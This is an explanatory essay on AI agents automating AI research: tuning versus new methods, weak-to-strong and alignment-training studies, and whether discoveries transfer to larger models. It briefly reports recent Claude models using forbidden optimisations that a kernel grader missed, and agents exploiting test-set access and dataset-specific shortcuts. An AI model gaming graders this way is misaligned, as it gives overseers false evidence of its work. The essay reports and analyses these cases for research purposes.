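*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* measured more carefully what agents gain from tuning and what they gain from writing new methods. Language models proposed ideas, software turned each idea into code and ran it, and an evolutionary search built on the ideas that worked. One task was pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, using a model with 124 million weights and 25 minutes of training. The other was post-training, the later stage that improves particular abilities, in which a model with 1.5 billion weights learned to solve maths problems.

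The search improved accuracy on the maths problems from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. In pre-training, the winning script reached a target error in 19.7 minutes, while the original code took 35.9. But the best human entry in the public speedrun took only 2.1 minutes, so the original code left a lot of room for improvement.

A language model sorted the ideas into changes to existing settings and changes that needed new code. The table shows the best result for each type. The original code had a text error of 3.255, and lower is better.

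| Model proposing the ideas | Maths accuracy, settings only | Maths accuracy, new code | Text error, settings only | Text error, new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2% | 60.0% | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.4% | 67.4% | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.4% | 61.6% | 3.147 | 3.141 |

Tuning did surprisingly well. In pre-training, changing settings alone gave Opus 4.5 about 95% of its total improvement and GPT-5 about 70%. The best maths result, from Sonnet 4.5, also counted as tuning, although it involved more than adjusting a number. The baseline method, GRPO, has a model answer each problem several times and makes the better answers more likely. It also has safeguards that limit the effect of answers written by a slightly older version of the model. Sonnet 4.5 found that training went better without these safeguards and then tuned the remaining settings.

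That discovery could easily fail elsewhere. The safeguards are meant to keep training stable, so a short run with a small model might work without them while a longer one breaks down. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* notes that the advantage applies to this set-up, and lists the lack of tests at larger scale or on other data as its first limitation. The 69.4% is also the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, measured on the same problems that guided the search, so selection has probably inflated it.

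In mid-2025, agents still had trouble reproducing improvements that people had already made. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) contains 19 tasks built from successive records in the NanoGPT speedrun. In each task, an agent started from the previous record's script and tried to reach the next record, either without hints or with hints ranging from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. The best models of the time struggled even with detailed hints. Later agents are clearly better at this. The company Prime Intellect ran about 10,000 agent experiments on a track of the speedrun where contestants may change only the optimizer, and found the agents very good at combining existing methods.

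The most ambitious recent result is *Athanor* (October 2026), in which four agents post-trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about 4 billion weights, in 104 hours for about $12,000. The agents optimised the model's average score on one set of tests and never knew about a second set that covered the same abilities.

| Model | Tests the agents used | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' version | 67.3 | 48.2 |
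| Instruct version released by Qwen's developer | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The agents' model kept its position on the hidden tests, which shows that it generalises to new questions and that the agents had not simply fitted the first set. Its lead over the developer's release is too small to call it better, but matching that release is still an achievement. The agents had no stronger model to learn from directly, though much of their public training data came from stronger models. These scores don't show whether the same recipe would suit a larger model.

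### Learning from a weaker model

Anthropic's first large study of automated alignment researchers dealt with a problem that could become important if AI systems outgrow human supervision. The task was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which are often wrong. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, the weak model had half a billion weights and the strong one 4 billion. The score was

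gap recovered = (method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

so 0 means that the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the bad labels did no harm.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about which of two chat answers people prefer, and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Part of this gap comes from selection, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say this effectively turned their test set into a validation set.

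They then applied two of the agents' methods to maths and coding problems, allowing new settings but no other changes. The better method worked on both. Tech and Business gives its scores as 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second method worked on maths but failed on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained judgement of which answers were right, and that judgement was much worse for code.

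The team also tried a method in Anthropic's production system, with Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The test was narrower than The Decoder's headline, which said that the results had vanished in production. The method tested had scored 0.78 on the original task and was not the agents' best. It too depended on the strong model's untrained preferences, which were too weak on the production data. The researchers had asked for these preferences in only one way, as a single-letter choice between two answers, and suspect that a better way of asking might have worked. The null result is therefore poor evidence about the method that scored 0.97, which they did not report trying on Sonnet 4.

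It does fit a broader pattern in the study, though, as the agents were particularly good at finding tricks that worked for one dataset or model. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On the coding task, another worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those groups tended to be right. These shortcuts also worked on the harder problems the team had set aside to test generalisation, because those problems came from the same process and had the same patterns. A test on different questions can therefore miss this kind of overfitting, which only an entirely new dataset is likely to expose.

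Small experiments can also reject good ideas. Methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed with these small models, but the researchers think they might work with more capable ones. Transfer tests would miss such methods because they only include ideas that the search kept.

### Reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested transfer much more thoroughly. Agents designed training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training time on one GPU.

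The fitness measure discouraged narrow solutions. For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated

share of gap closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

and took the geometric mean across the benchmarks. Because this mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following.

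The researchers checked the methods in three further settings:

- They scored them on a benchmark that the agents had never heard of. The method with the highest fitness improved on the untrained model for all ten problems.
- They used Petri, a tool in which a language model plays out difficult conversations and looks for bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.
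- They used the chosen methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted both on the unseen benchmark and in the Petri conversations.

The methods for the last two checks were chosen by their scores on the unseen benchmark, so that benchmark served as a meta-validation task. The Petri results are the cleanest evidence because they were not used to choose methods. In another experiment, agents that optimised a single benchmark did not find a method that generalised. This agrees with the results for learning rules and game-playing programs, where searching across varied tasks mattered a great deal.

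The increase in scale was still modest. The original models had about 2 to 7 billion weights, so the larger ones had at most about 35 billion. The tests also measured the same problem each agent was trying to fix, and training against one problem can make another worse. The study doesn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would often go through afterwards.

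To test the agent in conditions closer to production, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to improve, one that had not yet had most of its alignment training. This time the agent worked on all ten problems together, could only create training data, and had to avoid making any of the problems significantly worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on the Petri measure, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

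The early Opus 4.8 experiment is good evidence that the search method can work on a large model. But the agent searched directly on that model, so the experiment doesn't test whether improvements found on small models transfer to larger ones. The agent also optimised the Petri score used in the comparison, an advantage that Anthropic's general training presumably did not have.

### Anthropic's training-code task

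Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

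Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes what appears to be the same task, speeding up code that trains a small language model on CPUs. Opus 4.5 made the code 16.5 times as fast. The task is more like writing kernels than searching for a better optimizer, because the aim is to do a specified computation faster. Large laboratories train on thousands of specialised chips with code that experts have already optimised, so many of the gains available in this task may not be available to them.

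A speedup of 52 times means the new code takes about 2% of the original time. AlphaEvolve's improved kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The starting code explains much of this difference. Anthropic makes the same point in a footnote, where it warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speedup and recommends using it to compare models with one another or with a person on the same task.

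Read that way, the rise from 3 to 52 is strong evidence that newer models are better at optimising code of this kind. But neither document reports testing the faster code's techniques in another training program or on other hardware, so the rise is not evidence that the changes themselves transfer.

High scores on such tasks also need checking. In two variants of a kernel-writing task from the same set, recent Claude models often used forbidden optimisations that the grader did not detect. Anthropic stopped treating those two variants as reliable, but it has not reported the same problem for the training task.

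### Tuning, known techniques and new ideas

Agents are strongest at tuning and at combining published methods. Prime Intellect's agents were good at trying many values of a setting, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Some spent hours adjusting the same few settings. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) studied agents on nanochat and two other training contests, and also found that they combined and transferred known techniques. It adds that they proposed nothing as structurally new as the original transformer, though hardly any human researchers have proposed anything that new either.

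The agents that worked on misbehaviour also stayed close to published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on better answers that it had written itself, an approach based on earlier work. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly the standard method DPO. This may have helped the results transfer, because a published technique has usually worked in several settings already, while a new idea has worked only in the agent's own experiments.

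Settings lack this advantage, and the earlier results on augmentation and optimizers show that the best value often changes with model size. But settings are easy to retune. The weak-to-strong methods could use new settings when applied to maths and code, and a fair test of any agent's discovery should probably allow retuning too.

The most original methods are in the weak-to-strong study. One scored each training example partly by whether examples that the strong model represents similarly had the same label. The researchers say people might not have considered some of these ideas, although the ideas combine familiar elements. It is hard to tell whether a language model has had a new idea or is remembering a paper. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Opus 4.5 proposed mixing each token with the previous two or three, which closely resembles a recent human design and also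 resembles the short convolutions that the Primer search found in 2021.

Rewarding agents for results does not necessarily make them more inventive. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* also trained a language model by reinforcement learning to propose ideas that scored well. At first, 51 of its 128 ideas per round were versions of two simple changes, altering the normalisation layers and averaging saved weights. By the end, 119 were. Training improved the average idea but not the best one.

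Requiring novelty had mixed effects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran extra searches in which agents could test a method only if a language model judged it new enough. The winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those from ordinary searches. In the Petri conversations, which the searches had not optimised for, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

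## What would an automated research loop's discoveries spread to?

In an automated research loop, AI systems look for better ways to build AI, and the improved systems continue the search. Formulas, bug fixes and combinations of known techniques would spread most easily because others can copy them, but each has usually brought only a small gain. The largest gains in language models came from changes that help more as training runs grow, and a loop that experiments on small models could easily undervalue those changes. Kernels and heuristics often suit only the setting where a search found them, so the search method would spread further than the kernels and heuristics it finds.

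### The argument for wide spillover

People who expect such a loop to speed up progress everywhere usually reason like this:

1. The loop improves components that most AI systems share, such as optimizers, kernels and training code.
2. These components serve many domains. The same optimizer can train a model that writes code or one that predicts the properties of molecules.
3. A gain made for one purpose therefore reaches the others. It also reaches the AI system that does the research, which then finds the next improvement sooner.

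Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this feedback within AI software and weighs it against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the whole economy. In their model, progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, was enough for growth to become infinite within six years.

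*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) rejects this view but attributes a strong form of it to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and to the *AI 2027* scenario, among others. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would far surpass the best people at every cognitive task within a year of fully automated coding.

A discovery that doesn't generalise can also have wide benefits. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule may suit only Google's mix of jobs, but it frees computing power that Google can use for anything.

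### The argument that gains stay local

The opposing view is that a loop improves whatever its evaluator measures, on the models and chips available to it, and that the improvement fades elsewhere. Reed applies this to AI capabilities, arguing that models become good at what they practise, and that for most jobs there is plenty of text about the work but no record of the work itself. If so, an isolated loop would raise its models' test scores without making them much more useful. As an example of how misleading tests can be, he notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the answers that automatic grading accepts on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems.

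Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow an automated research loop but probably not stop it from accelerating. One objection it considers is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A better optimizer reduces the compute needed to learn from existing data in any domain, but it can't supply data that nobody has recorded. The components could therefore spread widely while abilities improve mostly in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter for the economy. Only the narrow ones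 need to improve for the loop to speed up.

They also describe how narrow progress could become broad. A loop might discover a learning method that needs far fewer examples and keeps learning while in use. Reed doubts that a loop could recognise such a method without testing it on a wide range of real problems. Past results partly support him, since learned update rules, game-playing programs and methods for training against misbehaviour all generalised better when the search used varied tasks. But those searches did not need access to the whole economy to get enough variety.

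### What people can copy and what they have to search for again

The argument for wide spillover holds for some forms of discovery much better than for others.

| Discovery | What spreads by copying | What needs new work |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, such as Swish or Lion | The formula, to almost any network | Tuning the learning rate and other settings |
| Learned rule, such as Celo2 or Disco103 | The trained weights, to some unfamiliar tasks | Choosing step sizes, and new training for very different tasks |
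| Kernel | Usually a correct result, and part of the speed | A new search for many chips and some input shapes |
| Mathematical identity | The whole result, wherever its conditions hold | Code that turns it into a saving of time |
| Heuristic, such as a packing rule | The rule, to similar inputs | A new search when the inputs change |
| Change made by a research agent | Bug fixes and known techniques | Retuning, and fresh tests on new data |

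Formulas and identities are fully shared components, because anyone can use them for any purpose, but they have added little to what people already had. Swish is nearly the same as GELU, and nobody has yet shown that the 48-multiplication scheme saves time. The packing rules and many of the kernels brought larger gains, but those gains depended on the data or the chip. Disco103 is the main exception, since it performed well on games that its search had not used.

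When a discovered improvement doesn't work in a new setting, people can run the search again there, which is already cheap for kernels. METR gave agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found the first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that repeating a search in a new setting could find the easy improvements for a modest sum.

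That works only if it is practical to score candidates in the new setting. It isn't practical for optimizers and architectures meant for the largest language models, so the argument for wide spillover depends most on discoveries transferring to those models.

### Gains that grow with scale

According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a key question is whether the important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to larger ones. If their benefits appear only in large runs, a research loop with a fixed amount of computing power will have trouble finding them.

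Researchers often express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs five times as much computation as the new one to reach the same error, the gain is 5. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) fitted records of past models and judged that methods whose gain changes with scale had contributed very little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly and concluded the opposite.

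They trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, at sizes from 1.6 to 29 million weights. For each design they fitted the curve

error − 1.9 = a · C⁻ᵏ

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, a is a constant and 1.9 is the error that no model could remove. The exponent k was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two errors equal shows that the transformer's gain grows in proportion to

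C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is now the transformer's computation. Each tenfold increase in it therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9 at an easy error target and 29 at a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, accounts for a factor of 3.7. All the other changes they considered together contribute a factor of only 2.6.

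Most automated searches have worked on changes like those in the last group. Gundlach and colleagues tested activation functions, normalisation, optimizers and learning-rate schedules, and each gave a gain below 2. For example, SwiGLU's gain over GELU was 1.17. When they reversed four newer choices in the transformer together, k fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, so the benefit of those choices barely depends on scale. This helps with transfer, because a small test can measure such a gain fairly well. But a loop that finds only changes of this kind will find mostly small gains.

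An automated research loop could reject the more valuable kind of discovery, whose advantage grows with scale. Suppose a new architecture is as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁸ operations, and its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. At 10¹⁶ operations it would need four times as much computation as the old one, so any search at that scale would discard it, even though it would need only a sixteenth as much at 10²² operations.

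People have already made a related mistake. Before Chinchilla, developers followed a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that advised increasing model size much faster than the amount of data. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in the paper's experiments. The Kaplan and Chinchilla recipes perform about equally well at some small sizes but diverge at larger ones.

The exact factors are very uncertain, because the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, even though they kept the curve fixed to the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations. LSTMs have also had much less tuning at large sizes than transformers. The gap between the two designs clearly grows within the range tested, but the models were small. Cunningham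 and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they write that the study shows conclusively that progress has favoured large scales.

The same experiments suggest that a loop could address this by testing its best candidates at several small sizes and favouring those whose gain grows with size. The final runs took three days on eight V100 GPUs, a chip from 2017, and were enough to show that the transformer's lead was growing. Testing at several sizes would need many more runs per candidate and would still miss a change that starts to help only beyond the tested range, but it would be far better than scoring candidates at one size.

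Small comparisons can also mislead people about where past progress came from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared successive open model designs with successive text collections and found that most of the improvement came from the data. But their models were small, so changes that help mainly at scale would have shown little of their value. The best choice of data can also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a paper claiming that filtering text helps when training uses little computation but does harm when it uses enough.

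Forethought's *Notes* argues that scale dependence doesn't settle how strong a loop would be. Scale dependence lowers estimates of how much past progress would have happened with fixed computing power. But larger runs may also open up methods that nobody could have recognised before, and there is no good way to know how many. Mixtures of experts may be one example. Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant twofold gain, while two papers cited in the *Notes* found gains of 7 and 20 times for large runs, and found that the gain grew with computation.

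Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the pessimistic case with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows. They also suggest that a real loop might do better. Researchers have looked for methods that suit large runs because their budgets kept growing, but a loop with a fixed budget would have a reason to look for methods that make the most of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

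Scale dependence also makes it harder to tell whether a loop is discovering anything. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if a laboratory keeps the same mixture-of-experts design and only increases the computation, the design's gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its gain over an ordinary transformer doesn't grow. A loop's progress is therefore best measured against a recent baseline trained with the same computation.

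### Why separate gains don't multiply

Two changes that each make training 1.4 times as fast will together make it almost twice as fast only if their savings don't overlap.

Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, of which instability wastes 40. Used alone, either a better normalisation method or a better optimiser saves 30 of those hours, which cuts the run to 70 hours, a speedup of 1.43. Together they can save at most the 40 wasted hours, so the run still takes at least 60 hours. The combined speedup is therefore at most 1.67, less than the 2.04 obtained by multiplying the two separate speedups. The optimiser's discoverers could accurately report a speedup of 1.43, but a laboratory that already uses the better normalisation method would get a speedup of at most 1.17 from it.

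Gundlach and colleagues measured a shortfall of this kind. The separate gains from four changes to the transformer multiply to a factor of 3.55, but all four together gave only 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain 7.9. The second comparison includes the first, so its shortfall is mostly the same one. The size of the shortfall depends on the method. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across model sizes. Individual training runs gave 2.7, and that method is probably closer to how the team measured the separate gains.

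Unlike in the example, they started with a modern transformer and removed one component at a time, so a component could look valuable because the others relied on it. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform even worse than it did in the Model T. Someone who copied one such component into an older design would gain less from it than the modern transformer lost without it. In both cases, the benefit of a discovery depends on what the new user already has.

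Gains also run out when a loop improves only one part of the work, as when AlphaEvolve's faster kernel could save only a small share of Gemini's training time. Some components also have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures. This would produce a burst of progress that slows once the other parts use most of the resources.

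### How transfer affects the feedback loop

Whether a loop keeps accelerating without more people or chips depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first factor at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The loop would then sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%. This assumes that Anthropic's staff became four times as productive while the index rose by 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold gain is very likely too high.

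Transfer matters mainly for the last factor. The estimate of 6.5 is based on how capability rises with training computation, and assumes that better algorithms help as much as extra computation. If only half of the measured gain from a loop's discoveries reached the next large model, the factor would fall to about 3.25 and the threshold would rise from 15% to about 31%.

That adjustment would be too harsh if machine-made discoveries transfer as well as human ones. The first factor comes from past progress, when many human ideas also failed to transfer, so the calibration already accounts for failures at that rate. The threshold would rise only if machine-made discoveries failed more often, and the comparisons of searched and hand-designed architectures gave no clear sign that they do. However, those comparisons included very few searched designs, and a loop that runs thousands of small tests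 applies much stronger selection than a person who tries a few ideas.

Other analyses also treat the extent of transfer as unknown. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists things a developer could measure to distinguish self-amplifying progress from merely fast progress, including how well improvements carry over into successor systems. Two members of Cunningham's team write in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that an acceleration could fizzle out if AI's gains were specific to research or to certain algorithms. They don't find the evidence for either limit overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

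### What the published record leaves out

Researchers mostly publish searches that worked, so the record overstates how often a search finds anything useful. The direction of bias in later tests is less clear, because discoverers tend to report the settings where their method did well, while outsiders tend to re-test famous methods with large claims, where results can fall furthest short.

Companies probably keep some of the best results secret, since they have little reason to publish a change that makes their largest models cheaper to train. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed lesser-known innovations, and Patel and Han compared designs that contain only publicly known changes. The public record could therefore make a loop look weaker than it is. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the share of technical advances produced by AI. That would help,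 as would knowing how many of those advances worked at full scale.

Secrecy also limits spillover directly. Anyone could copy a new activation function in a minute, but only if its discoverer releases it. A discovery could improve every model in one company and reach nobody else until a former employee disclosed it, someone published it or another group found it independently.

Most of the cases are also old for such a fast-changing field. Random mutations produced Lion, and AlphaEvolve's first published results came from Gemini 2.0 models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of Anthropic's comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computation spent on internal coding assistance grew a hundredfold in six months. Most of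 what these newer systems have found is not public.

Stronger searchers might choose more general ideas and design better tests of transfer. They might also be better at finding flaws in an evaluator. But they would still need large runs to test any change that helps only at scale, so the older record is probably a better guide to that problem than to the quality of their ideas.
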